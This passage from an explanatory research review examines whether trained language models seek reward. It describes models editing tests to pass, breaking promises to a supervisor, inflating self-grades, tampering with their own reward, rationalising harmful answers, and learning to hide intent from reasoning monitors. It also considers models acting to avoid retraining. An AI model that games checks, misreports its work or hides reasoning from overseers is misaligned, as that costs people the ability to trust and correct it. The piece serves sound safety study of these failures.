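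To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the authority each version was trained to please. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

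They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of two of the four authorities, one of three coding-style features and one of two directions of preference. Across 14 sets of tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the trend isn't just a growing tendency to absorb documents. The trend was much clearer in some sets of tasks than in others.

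Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
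|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though in the same documents OpenAI's leadership favoured completion. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

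Training a model to reward-hack also made it more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks, which they learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference about list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so wouldn't explain why the models also adapted their coding style.

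The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that thoughts about the grader help some models earn reward, which is the condition under which Turner expects training to strengthen those thoughts.

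### Reward as an end or as a means

The o3 results can't show whether a checkpoint values the grader's approval for its own sake. Suppose one model wants only approval, while another wants to avoid being retrained and believes that low scores lead to retraining. Both have reason to break the promise if they believe the grader rewards completion, and to keep it if they believe the grader rewards honesty. The experiment changes only that belief, so it can't separate the two motives. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish them either.

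A test would have to distinguish models that want reward itself from models that want what reward leads to. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container. The model could set its own reward to the maximum, but the developers might then decide not to deploy it. Four motives, in simplified form, would lead to the following behaviour.

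| Main motive | If the documents reverse what the grader rewards | In an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Follows the grader | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Influence through being deployed | Follows the grader if high scores lead to deployment | Declines, to stay eligible for deployment |
| A long-term goal | Follows the grader if approval protects the goal | Declines, to protect the goal |
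| Doing what the developers want | Follows the developers | Declines |

Only the first of these models fits the theorems about reward-maximisers. A model that earns approval to protect a long-term goal is closer to the realistic agent.

The honest test also has weaknesses. A reward-seeker may not believe the offer, since the developers could interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If the developers train against models that fail the test, the models that remain may be reward-seekers that have learned to distrust such offers, or models that care about being deployed. Passing would then be weaker evidence of good motives.

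### Trained agents that can alter their own reward

Tampering experiments give an agent a way to control its own reward and measure how often the agent uses it. The best-known early example is a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which language models trained on gameable tasks occasionally rewrote their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* adds that neither retraining the models not to game earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. Turner cites the same experiment as support for his view, because the models almost never took an option that would have raised their reward.

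Models tamper much more often when tampering is easy to find. Africa and Ting tested their theorem by having two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external score. In a control condition, the models did not grade themselves.

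When Llama's own grades set its reward for summarising news articles, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they did not affect the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they set it. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got 75% of the answers right.

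The setup satisfies the theorem's conditions by construction, because a grade of 1 is always available and always earns the maximum reward. The summary's quality doesn't affect the reward, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that the model weighed the task against reward and chose reward. The result shows that ordinary training finds a tampering action if the model is likely to try it, but not that a model would search for one.

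Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, reports a failure that no theorem about optimal policies predicts. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three artificial needs, for exploring, grasping and opening things, which start at 0.5 and grow over time. Its drive $D$ is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. At each step, the agent gets a bonus equal to the fall in $D$. Over an episode of $T$ steps the bonuses add up to

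$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le0.75.$$

In some runs, the agent can also press a button that sets all its needs to zero. An episode in which it fails to reach the goal earns at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. Each of the 200 sampled layouts has a route to the goal that earns more than that, so an optimal agent completes the task. On the best routes found, the agent presses the button once or twice.

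The trained agents did not behave this way. Those with the button had mostly failed to learn the task, rather than learned to tamper. With the button, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, none of the 20 runs learned it with the button, and all 20 did without it. The agents with the button earned a discounted return of about 0.7, while the best routes earned at least 1.46. Their choices stayed close to random, and where needs grew slowly, they pressed the button less often than a random policy would.

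One possible explanation is that the button removed the bonuses that normally guide the agent towards the goal. Picking up the key near the start gives a bonus of about 0.25. Once the agent has reset its needs, the same step gives almost nothing, since the whole drive averaged less than 0.05 in these runs. A penalty of 0.1 per press got the agent doing the task again in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3.

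A reward found by automated search was no more robust. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used two search methods to try 240 candidate rewards in environments without a reset button. Agents trained with a reward chosen this way averaged a success rate of 0.83 over training. When Metoyer added a free reset button and trained them again, the average fell to 0.14.

### Training that works against good behaviour

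Even when tampering isn't possible, rewarding a model for bad behaviour can also affect its other behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that training a model on overt reward hacking made it behave worse on prompts unlike those in its training. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting, reduces the effect but doesn't reliably prevent it.

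In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a model with firmly established values would resist such training. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that required it to avoid harm and never game an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. Models trained on the constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps, but by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. The reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

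In the other experiment, models trained in programming environments that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models with the constitution also learned to cheat, but they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training.

The theorem on goal preservation doesn't predict that these models would keep their values. The theorem's realistic agent can foresee each change to its utility function and refuse it. A language model in training chooses only its answers, and the algorithm updates its weights afterwards. The model could protect its values only by adjusting its answers, which would require it to understand how it was being trained and to care about the result.

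Training can also make reward hacking harder to see. Khursheed and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who found that monitoring a model's written reasoning catches reward hacking in programming tasks far better than monitoring its actions alone. But training a model against such a monitor teaches it to hide its intent. In MONA's loan experiment, the model similarly hid nationality in its tone. Developers who judge a model's motives by reading its reasoning therefore need to avoid basing the reward on that reasoning.

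### Assumptions that the experiments test

Most of the theorems assume that the agent maximises its observed reward. The o3 checkpoints came closer to doing this as training went on, in that their behaviour depended more on what they believed the grader rewarded. But the tests let them choose between actions that a grader might favour, not control the grader, so the results are weak evidence about whether the same checkpoints would use a delusion box.

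Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument begins with an agent that can tell its reward apart from what the reward is meant to measure. Models that distinguish the grader's preferences from those of users and developers seem able to do this. These experiments provide no evidence for the later steps, in which the agent runs a test and secures lasting control.

Friedl and colleagues assume that, as far as developers know, training is as likely to produce an honest agent as one that predicts its evaluator. In the o3 run, however, continued training increased the grader's influence. If the same happens in other runs, this assumption is too optimistic for this kind of training.

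Trained agents don't always learn the optimal policy. Denison and colleagues' models rarely tampered when tampering would have earned more reward, and Metoyer's agents failed at a task that their own reward favoured completing. A proof that a policy is optimal therefore doesn't show that training will produce it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which put language models into text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about flawed rewards. It attributes the hacking it observed to capable models optimising proxies, and suggests that better exploration may not be enough to fix it.
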